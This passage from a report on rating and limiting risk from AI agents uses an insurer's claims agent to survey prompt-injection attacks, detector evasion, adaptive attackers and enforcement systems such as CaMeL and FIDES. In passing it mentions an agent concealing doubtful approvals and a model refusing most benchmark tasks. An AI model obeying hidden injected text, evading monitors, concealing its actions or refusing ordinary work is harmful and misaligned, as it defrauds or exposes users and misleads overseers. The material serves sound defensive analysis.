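The reviewer writes each risk by combining an element, a failure mode and a hazard. The framework has three failure modes: the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. It also has nine kinds of hazard, including data breaches and discriminatory content. For the claims agent, one risk might be that hidden text in an invoice makes it approve payments for treatment nobody received. Here the element is business transactions, the failure mode is external manipulation, and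 the hazard is illegal activity (fraud).

Not every combination makes sense, and the framework suggests keeping only risks supported by research or real cases. Its draft register has 46 risks and 88 controls. An auditor could not yet rely on the numbering, because one worked example cites risks 53 and 54 and another has 48 applicable risks.

The reviewer then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and the organisation sets minimum impact and likelihood scores. In the example of an agent that researches topics online, the minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Applying them reduces the 38 applicable risks to 10, for which the register lists 17 recommended controls.

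Under those minimums, a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 drops off the list, which is hard to justify in a review that assumes the agent is already compromised. A reviewer could fix this by giving every risk of external manipulation a likelihood of 5, so that only its impact decides whether it stays.

The controls have three levels. Organisations must adopt Level 0 controls as written and should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls, while Level 2 controls are recommendations for high-risk systems. One Level 1 control for business transactions is to let the agent only propose a payment and have a separate program carry it out. That would suit the claims agent, since the separate program can check the account and the amount. A filter to detect prompt injection is at Level 0, but keeping agents away from personal data unless they strictly need it is only at Level 2. An insurer with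 400,000 medical histories would have good reason to make the data limit compulsory as well.

The register's main gap is combinations of capabilities. Changing bank details comes under file and data management, and approving a payment comes under business transactions. A reviewer could rate each as tolerable without recording that together they let an attacker redirect other people's money. Khoo and colleagues mention such combinations among the residual risks, which remain after the organisation applies its controls, but give no procedure for finding them.

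### Rules about combinations

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attack on Shaw's vendor checklist needed all three. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users to avoid the combination because no filter reliably stops these attacks.

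Each of the three is easy to overlook. A tool that can load an image from a web address can send data out, because the address can contain the stolen text. A single tool can supply all three. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read public comments written by an attacker, access private code and publish a proposed change containing what it had found.

The claims agent has all three parts of the trifecta. Restricting its email to registered clinics and addresses on file would remove most of its outside communication, if it has no other way to send data out. But an attacker could still use the agent to change a policyholder's bank details and approve a payment. That theft doesn't require private data to leave the company, so the trifecta doesn't cover it.

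Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the third property. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties in a session requires supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. A new session starts the model with a fresh context, so text from the old session can no longer influence it. Meta also allows an agent to change properties partway through a session. For example, it could browse the internet without access to private data, then gain that access after its ability to communicate is permanently disabled.

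The claims agent has A, B and C. A health insurer can't drop A, because it can't limit claims to trusted senders, and without B the agent couldn't look up a policy. The insurer could drop C only by having a person approve every payment, and it would then lose most of the benefit it bought the agent for.

The insurer could instead split the work between two sessions. One would read the invoice and fill in a form with the amount, the clinic's registration number and a treatment code. The other would receive the form and approve the payment. This helps only if ordinary software checks that the form contains nothing else. A free-text box for "remarks" would carry an attacker's instructions into the second session. Even with a strict form, the second session would approve a well-made false invoice.

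Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", because an agent that reads strangers' text and changes things can do harm without seeing private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters, so an agent without B can change things only in places like an isolated test environment. Meta relabelled the combination "lower risk".

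Ayzenberg's answer makes the rule safer but also changes it. If B covers every system that matters, an agent that can change such a system automatically has both B and C. For harmful changes, the Rule of Two then reduces to a single requirement that untrusted text must not be able to cause a consequential change unless a person or another reliable check approves it. Which agents this affects depends on which systems the insurer regards as sensitive. For example, a marketing agent that reads public comments and posts on the company's social media account could falsely announce that all policies have lapsed, even though it might seem harmless.

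Meta lists other risks that the rule doesn't cover, including the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges and users who approve a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't measure how large a loss the agent could cause. An agent that can refund €20 and one that can transfer €20 million may have the same three properties, and adding a payment cap doesn't change the result. Because the rule applies to one session at a time, a reviewer can miss an attack that passes through memory from one session to the next.

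### Methods that start from attacks

A threat-led review begins with what attackers do and looks for places in the system where they could do it. Microsoft's STRIDE is the best-known method. It is named after the initials of six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The reviewer checks each component, and each connection between components, for all six.

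For the claims agent, information disclosure and elevation of privilege lead to dangers that a capability review would find anyway, but repudiation and denial of service add some it might miss. Repudiation means that someone can deny an action. If the log records only "claims service approved payment", the insurer can't show which email led to the payment. The payment limit creates a denial-of service risk, since an attacker who submits 300 tiny claims every hour could use up the whole allowance and leave genuine claimants waiting.

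MAESTRO is a newer threat-modelling framework designed for agents. It divides a system into layers, from the model up to the other agents it works with, and the reviewer looks for threats within and between the layers. Khoo and colleagues count it among the methods that can uncover poisoned data and impersonated agents, but they consider these methods very complex for developers without security training and too reliant on human oversight.

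*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a shorter checklist. It is the current list for agents from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security. The examples below apply its ten entries to the insurer.

| OWASP entry | How it could affect the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an invoice replaces the agent's task |
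| Tool misuse | The agent emails medical records to a stranger |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A claimant uses the agent's access to change another person's bank details |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A supplier's update to the invoice reader contains hostile code |
| Unexpected code execution | An attachment makes the program that opens it run commands |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note saved on Tuesday misleads the agent on Friday |
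| Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges a message to the treasury agent |
| Cascading failures | A wrong price list causes overpayments, and the treasury agent moves money to cover them |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing summary persuades a clerk to approve a false claim |
| Rogue agents | The agent approves doubtful claims to clear its queue and conceals this |

How an attacker gained control of an agent can determine which limits still hold, so the route matters even in a capability review, which assumes that the attacker already has control. An attacker who controls the agent's choices through an email still can't make a payment above the €2,000 cap, but one who has tampered with the payment tool may have removed the cap. Reviewers who begin with capabilities usually assume that the tools work correctly, and the supply-chain entry prompts them to check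 this assumption.

Rating each agent separately makes it easy to miss attacks that pass through several agents. In the talk *Every Component Passed Review*, security architect Schneider describes a customer-service system with four agents. The triage agent talks to customers, the knowledge agent looks up documents, the transaction agent changes accounts and moves money, and the supervisor agent handles approvals and keeps the logs. A customer hides an instruction in a support ticket. The triage agent passes it on as part of the case, and the transaction agent acts on it because it trusts messages from the triage agent. The supervisor agent logs the transaction as legitimate because every message followed the agreed procedure.

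A reviewer using the Rule of Two could easily approve each of these agents, because the triage agent reads untrusted text but can't access an account, and the transaction agent moves money but never reads a customer's message. Schneider finds the route by dividing the system into five zones (inputs, planning, tools, memory and messages between agents) and following an attack from one zone to the next. The reviewer then draws an attack tree, which is like an attack graph but has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. The tree marks which steps are alternatives and which must happen together.

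Schneider also attaches estimates to the steps. In one illustration, a filter blocks about 85% of injections and another safeguard about 70%. If the two fail independently, 4.5% of attacks get past both (0.15 × 0.30). Their failures may well be correlated, because wording that fools one language-based check could fool another. With these estimates, the method again depends on how well the safeguards detect attacks, and its result is only as accurate as the estimates.

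Threat-led methods have a weakness too, since they can miss attacks that nobody has listed. The same label can also mean different things to different people. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use "rogue agents" for agents that act on their own aims or conceal what they do, while Schneider uses it for agents that nobody authorised but everyone relies on. A reviewer could reasonably use a capability method to find the worst-case action, then a threat-led one to look for ways around the limits meant to prevent it.

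### What evidence supports the ratings

At a minimum, different reviewers using a rating method should give the same agent similar ratings, and agents with high ratings should turn out to be more dangerous than agents with low ones. The Cloud Security Alliance presents no results on either point. Khoo and colleagues say that their framework has had no empirical evaluation yet. They compared it with three others, including an earlier OWASP guide and Google's principles for agents, and recorded no formal evaluation or benchmark for any of the three.

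In *ARCvisor*, Foo, Khoo and Lee describe a small pilot of software that applies the GovTech framework. Language models suggest which capabilities an agent has and score its risks, and people correct the results. Participants from the agency's own governance and engineering teams rated the tool 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy, and all of them said it more than halved the time an assessment took. These results are participants' opinions of how convenient the tool was and how correct it seemed. The pilot did not compare separate reviewers' ratings of the same agent or follow the agents to see what went wrong.

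One participant reported that the software had missed a capability of his system. This is more serious than a wrong score because the assessment then leaves out every risk attached to that capability. Shared software could also make reviewers seem to agree when they have only accepted the same suggestion.

Reviewers will probably disagree about some scores, and because the factors are multiplied, small disagreements can change the total substantially. The claims agent scored 2 for autonomy because it works within limits. But the Cloud Security Alliance also gives a high score to systems that chain tools together, and the claims agent does that when it looks up a policy and then approves a payment. A reviewer who chose 3 would get a total of 81 instead of 54. Another who scored every factor one point lower than the original reviewer would get 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 8.

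A reviewer's general impression of an agent may also influence all four scores, as Ali and colleagues suspected had happened with the panel at the bank. A reviewer who finds an agent alarming might give it a higher score on each one.

Testing whether ratings predict losses will be difficult because the worst case should be rare, so an agent could run for years without an incident and still deserve a high rating. An insurer can check its own estimate more directly by giving testers control of a copy of the agent, with dummy accounts and records, and asking them to exceed the worst case that the reviewer wrote down. If they succeed, the estimate was too low. One serious attempt that fails is some evidence for the estimate, and the published scores do not yet have comparable evidence behind them.

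### Does every agent with a general-purpose tool score "catastrophic"?

An agent that can run code or operate a web browser can do almost anything the computer allows, so a reviewer who asks for the worst case may write "anything" every time. Every such agent would then get the highest rating, and the rating would not help anyone choose between them.

This objection is right about a review that looks only at tools. Suppose the insurer gives the claims agent a tool for running code to calculate complicated reimbursements. If the code runs on a machine that stores the key to the payment service, an attacker's program could use the key to bypass a €2,000 cap in the harness.

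The insurer could place limits where the code can't avoid them, by running it in an isolated environment with no network connection and no stored keys. The tool would be just as general as before, but its reach would be much smaller, because the worst outcome for the rest of the company would be a wrong calculation. Khoo and colleagues make isolation a Level 0 control for code that agents write, with network access blocked by default. Willison (2026) similarly endorses running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no cloud credentials.

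OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) has useful terms for this difference. The *reachable surface* is the data, systems, actions and destinations available to the agent. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with the controls in force. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before a person or another system must make an independent decision. For example, a coding agent may be able to write any program, but if it can only propose changes to the company's software, its maximum completed effect is a bad proposal.

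For payments, the reviewer can calculate the maximum loss. Neither a per-payment cap nor an hourly cap is enough, because the loss keeps growing until somebody notices. At €600,000 an hour, a compromised claims agent could pay out €36 million over a 60-hour weekend. If the payment service itself enforced a cap of €100,000 a day, the loss over the same weekend would be at most €400,000, because 60 hours can touch no more than four calendar days. That is still a large loss, but the insurer can compare it with its reserves and insurance cover.

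Spending limits don't prevent other kinds of harm. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that renews a subscription because it is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are both within the rules, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a new contract. Disclosure is even harder to remedy, because nobody can take back a medical record once a stranger has read it. The insurer needs to limit how many records the agent can open, since requiring approval for outgoing emails doesn't undo what the agent has already read and may not cover every way the data could leave.

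The reply also depends on the limits working, so a reviewer should rate the agent twice, once without the limits and once with only the tested ones. If the claims agent scores 54 without them and 24 with them, the difference depends on a handful of enforcement points, and the insurer knows which ones to retest after every change.

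## Experiments on detecting attacks

The insurer can rate the claims agent with and without its limits and still not know how often an attack would succeed. Researchers and AI laboratories estimate this by attacking agents and counting how many attacks succeed. Some recent models resist almost every attack in one test and fail repeatedly in another, so anyone who relies on a score needs to know how the testers got it.

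### What the tests measure

The missed-attack rate is the share of attacks that a filter or monitor lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs or actions that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed against the whole agent. It is usually lower than the missed-attack rate, because the model does not act on many of the injections that reach it. If a filter misses 20% of attacks and the model acts on 10% of those, 2% of attacks succeed.

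*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the injected text affected the agent's behaviour and the attacker's goal was achieved. Where a goal had a concrete effect, the study looked for it in sent emails, transaction records or security settings.

Success rates also depend on whether they are measured per attempt or per scenario, and a vendor could accurately quote either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In one configuration, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, but 45% of the scenarios had at least one success.

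These rates do not measure the size of the loss. In LivePI, forwarding a summary of a private inbox and transferring cryptocurrency each count as one success.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent resists 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who sends it 300 malicious emails has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of succeeding at least once.

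Attempts on the same agent are rarely independent, since an agent that ignores one wording will often ignore similar ones. The table shows three hypothetical cases with an average success rate of 1%.

| How the 1% arises | Chance of at least one success in 300 attempts on one agent | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt on every agent has a 1% chance | 95% | 3 |
| One agent in 10 is vulnerable, and 10% of attempts on it succeed | 10% | 3 |
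| One agent in 100 obeys every time, and the others never do | 1% | 3 |

The expected number of successes is n × p in every row, so the expected loss is the same whether or not attacks succeed independently. But the losses cluster. In the last row, most organisations lose nothing, while an unlucky one suffers 300 successful attacks. Clusters can also span organisations because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

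Published results fall between these extremes. If attempts were independent, a 2.05% success rate per attempt would have produced at least one success in about 98% of the coding scenarios after 200 attempts, but the observed figure was 45%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independence would predict 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Assuming independence overstates the risk here, although the success rate still rose more than thirteenfold between one attempt and a hundred. The same assumption could understate the risk if an attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt.

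### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose the claims agent receives 5,000 messages a day and two of them contain an injection. A filter catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Over ten days it catches 18 of the 20 attacks and raises about 500 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

18 / (18 + 500) ≈ 3.5%

or about one in 29. The clerk who checks them will mostly be clearing innocent policyholders, and may start to do it without reading closely.

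The same filter would look far better in a laboratory test with 100 attacks and 100 harmless messages, where it would raise 90 real alarms and one false one. A buyer therefore has to recalculate the figures for the traffic the agent will actually get. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 26%, but only if the filter still caught as many attacks, and a stricter threshold usually misses more.

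### Attacks on a live agent

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an agent with access to a user's files, messages and other services, on a real server. They gave it working but controlled accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet, then ran 169 attacks with each of five models. The overall attack success rate ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%.

The last column below leaves out group chats and code repositories, which the claims agent doesn't use.

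| Model | All 169 attacks | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Email, documents and public web posts (150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 2% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 6% | 12% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 20% | 34% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 6% | 50% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 12% | 30% | 20.7% |

All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against every model. OpenClaw gave the model messages from strangers in the group with the same label as messages from the user, so a better model helped little. These attacks account for 15 of the 18 successes against Opus 4.6. The total score depends heavily on how many cases of each kind the testers included, so an insurer would learn more from the results for the channels its own agent reads.

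The same researchers then added a two-layer defence. One layer searches incoming text for suspicious patterns. The other checks each tool call against fixed rules before it runs, and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. During ordinary work, the defence sent eight of 899 tool calls (0.89%) to a person and blocked one (0.11%).

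This result is encouraging for a fairly simple defence, but it is narrow. The researchers wrote the rules for these attacks and tested the defence with only one model. They also counted a harmful call as intercepted when it went to a person, so the 0% holds only if that person refuses it. The second layer is closer to an enforcement point than to a detector, so it is hard to credit detection with the whole improvement. If the claims agent made five tool calls for each of its 5,000 daily messages, the same rate would mean about 250 interruptions a day.

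### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test replays known attacks, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) compared the two on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to extract harmful content. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

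Two of the defences use extra instructions or markings to keep the model on the user's task. Fixed attacks on them succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of four separate detectors, three missed more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth missed 71%. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector could not flag them without raising many more false alarms.

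On a selected subset of scenarios, participants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them, compared with 69% for an automated search.

These attackers had plenty of computing power, and the automated attack on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score. A fraudster writing to an insurer would often lack these advantages. The experiment shows that a determined attacker can break the defences, but not how often this would happen in a real mailbox. Nasr and colleagues regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their finding casts more doubt on fixed tests than on detectors, because a score near zero on such a test may only mean that nobody has yet tried to beat that defence.

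### What the laboratories publish

AI laboratories report their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards use a benchmark that grew out of public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes one such competition, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder gives a rate of 4.7% for a single attempt on Opus 4.5, about nine times higher, probably because that figure comes from a test with very strong attacks.

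The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 has unusually detailed results. The added safeguards are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and, in the browser test, a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark, one attempt | 0.1% | – |
| Fixed benchmark, within 15 attempts | 1.0% | – |
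| Coding, earlier adaptive attacker | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios, but the security company Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks before the newer test. The attack success rate rose even more against another model, Claude Opus 5, from 2.68% to 90.93% without probes and from 0.39% to 18.21% with them. An organisation that had used 0.39% in its risk calculation would have underestimated the better attacker's success rate by a factor of 47. Anthropic calls the new test highly permissive because the attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each, and real attackers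 usually can't do either.

Even if future attacks resemble the tested ones, the perfect browser score of 0 out of 110 scenarios is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.7%, at 95% confidence. The test also did not include attacks adapted to Fable 5.1 and its safeguards, because the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7.

The model that answers a request may also not be the one the organisation chose. A separate classifier can pass a request for Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8 when it detects a possible cybersecurity risk. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, with none in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The attack success rate therefore applies to the whole product, not to Fable 5.1 alone, and could change if requests were routed differently.

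A buyer also cannot multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards to estimate their combined failure rate with much confidence. Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate by 77% against Fable 5.1, but by only 19% against Claude Sonnet 5 (from 19.47% to 15.76%, with extended reasoning on). This is probably because the attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 were also good at evading the probes. Such correlated failures would make Schneider's 4.5% estimate for two filters too low.

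Comparing laboratories is harder because they don't necessarily publish equivalent tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's July figures for how often attacks succeeded within 15 attempts: 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%, on a benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%. Gray Swan ran these tests. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors and uses a score on which higher is better.

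The figures also go out of date quickly. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's in every prompt-injection test. The same model refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models in the comparison, so a good injection score doesn't show that a model will refuse requests from dishonest staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1, and an organisation that switches to it will need new figures.

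### What detection can do that limits cannot

Detection is imperfect, but organisations still need it. VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5% for a browser agent running on Opus 4.8. An organisation that left them off would face about 60 times as many successful attacks under those test conditions.

Detection also covers harmful uses of actions that the agent needs for its job. The claims agent can pay €1,900 for physiotherapy that never took place without exceeding its payment limit, and it can email one patient's record to another patient's registered clinic. A monitor might detect the false claim if the clinic has billed for more hours than there are in a day, and the misdirected email if the patient whose record was sent has never been to that clinic. The insurer could not forbid such payments and emails without making the agent much less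 useful.

Early detection also reduces the loss from a successful attack. The claims agent can pay out €600,000 an hour, so an alarm that stops it after ten minutes limits the payments to €100,000.

An alarm can even make repeated attempts work against the attacker. Suppose again that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, but each failed attempt has a 20% chance of raising an alarm, after which the insurer blocks the sender for good. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the first alarm is

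0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 4.8%

compared with 95% for 300 attempts without alarms. A mediocre detector can therefore be valuable if somebody acts on its warnings. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can return under a new name, or practise on a copy of the agent elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so today's detection rates may not last.

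### Expected loss and the largest loss

Expected loss combines how often losses occur with how large they are, so very different risks can have the same expected loss. In the table, the insurer expects ten serious, independent attempts a year and can choose between a very good detector and a daily payment cap. The table assumes that the insurer loses the most an attacker could take over a 60-hour weekend each time an attempt succeeds.

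| | Very good detector, no daily cap | Weaker detector, €100,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 0.1% | 9% |
| Loss per success | €36 million | €400,000 |
| Expected loss in a year | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Chance of at least one success | 1% | 61% |
| Loss if all ten attempts succeed | €360 million | €4 million |

If the insurer can absorb a loss of €10 million, it can survive the capped agent's recurring losses, but the other agent could bankrupt it. With both the detector and the cap, the expected loss falls to €4,000 a year, and the largest loss from ten attempts stays at €4 million.

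Expected loss is enough for some decisions. A shop whose agent issues refunds of up to €20 can count its losses every month and adjust the filter. It doesn't need a worst-case figure unless the refunds could add up to a dangerous amount before anyone notices.

A regulated firm also needs the upper bound when losses from a single compromise could exceed its reserves, or when its estimate of the attack success rate comes from a test whose results might not hold against a better attacker. The bound has to come from limits that hold even if every detector fails.

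It also needs the bound when money can't undo the harm. With the same ten attempts and a 0.1% success rate, the claims agent's access to 400,000 policyholders gives an expected disclosure of 4,000 records a year. But if each success exposed the whole database, the insurer would disclose nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and everyone's medical history in the other. If the harness opened only the record for the current claim, a successful attack could expose only that record.

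## Experiments on limiting what agents can do

A limit that must hold when every detector fails can't depend on the model's judgement. Researchers have therefore built systems in which a program outside the model checks each proposed tool call. Depending on the system, the program may check the agent's original plan, where the data came from, the call's details or the agent's earlier actions.

An insurer could stop every attack by refusing every tool call, so researchers also measure how much ordinary work the agent still completes. Most use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack. Testers run each task on its own, then again with injected instructions meant to make the agent do something else.

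### A plan that the data cannot change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models. The planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program for the task's steps. The quarantined model processes emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but has no tools. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before every tool call, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

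The claims agent's program might fetch an invoice, have the quarantined model extract the amount, look up the policy, and approve the payment if the policy covers the treatment. Text hidden in the invoice could change the amount or whether the agent pays, because the program already contains both outcomes, but it could not add a step that changes somebody's bank details. Researchers call this guarantee control-flow integrity. It depends on the user's request and the tools being trustworthy, and on the interpreter tracking the origin of data correctly.

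In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction, and the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. All three agents ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2.

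The researchers' fix gives each request two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter keeps all tool output out of the instruction channel. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. In the table, the attack success rates come from 949 attacks per model, and the other columns show the share of ordinary tasks completed.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With the repair |
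|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its completion figures cover only the other 45.

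Running CaMeL on each agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the repair cut it to zero. CaMeL ran without data policies, so this result does not cover attackers who alter the data in a permitted step. The interpreter can also fail to track untrusted data that affects a value only by determining which branch of the program runs.

Most of the lost work came from the agent having to write its plan before seeing the data. If an invoice turns out to cover two patients, an ordinary agent can look up a second policy, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that. Stronger models generally write better programs, but not on every test. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, the repaired system lowered GPT-5.5's score by 8 percentage points and Fable 5's by about 20.

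GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so the model completed less work with CaMeL and was not measurably more secure. CaMeL could still be useful, since adaptive attackers might succeed, but a fixed benchmark can no longer measure how much such a limit would help a strong model.

### Labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system that attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read it. The labels follow Denning's rule for combining data, so anything the model writes after reading untrusted text also counts as untrusted.

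The harness can apply two policies before each tool call. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. The permitted-flow policy allows the agent to send data only to people who have permission to read it.

With these checks alone, the agent could do little after opening its first email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or ask a quarantined model about the text. If the planning model opens the variable itself, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted.

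The quarantined model can be restricted to certain forms of answer, such as yes or no. A policy may accept such an answer from an untrusted source because it has little room for an instruction.

FIDES guarantees that data cannot flow directly to a place its labels forbid, but it does not stop an observer from learning something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the tools and the agent's configuration are trustworthy.

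With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. The researchers had labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels covered every field the attacks used. An insurer doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so its labels could miss some.

### One malicious email to the claims agent

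Suppose a claimant sends a €90 physiotherapy invoice and hides a line of white text on its white background. In that line, the claimant tells the agent that a new compliance rule requires it to first change the bank account on someone else's policy, number 73051, and then approve €2,000 to the new account.

The insurer has labelled its own instructions and policy records trusted and all incoming mail untrusted. Changing bank details and approving payments require a trusted decision and a trusted account number. The amount may come from an invoice if it is a number no greater than 2,000.

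1. The agent starts with the insurer's instruction to process new claims. Its context is trusted.
2. A tool fetches the email and invoice. The harness labels them untrusted, stores them in a variable and gives the planning model the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks the quarantined model for the amount, the clinic's registration number and a treatment code. The hidden text might distort these values, but the form has no room for an instruction.
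4. The planning model finds the policy linked to the sender's verified address and proposes paying €90 to the account on record. The harness allows the payment.

In this case the attack fails without any refusal, because the planning model never sees the hidden text. But if the form comes back incomplete and the planning model opens the email instead, it could see that text.

5. The planning model's context now contains untrusted text, so the harness marks its later decisions as untrusted.
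6. The planning model obeys the hidden text and asks to change the account on policy 73051. The harness requires a trusted decision, finds an untrusted one and refuses.
7. The planning model asks to pay €2,000 to the attacker's account. The harness refuses the payment because both the decision and the account number are untrusted.

This process does not depend on recognising the email as an attack, so the harness would also block the legitimate €90 payment after step 5, and a clerk would have to handle it.

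The protection disappears if a tool drops the labels. For example, if the agent saved the invoice text in its claims notes and the treasury agent treated those notes as trusted, the hidden instruction would have the same effect as the one in the job applicants' database.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that deterministic policies cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, citing the work on FIDES and CaMeL. The FIDES results, all with GPT-4o, show how this figure could arise. The last column below weights each setting by its number of tasks.

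| Tasks completed | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | All 97 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary agent with label policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 40.8% |
| FIDES with label policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 51.7% |

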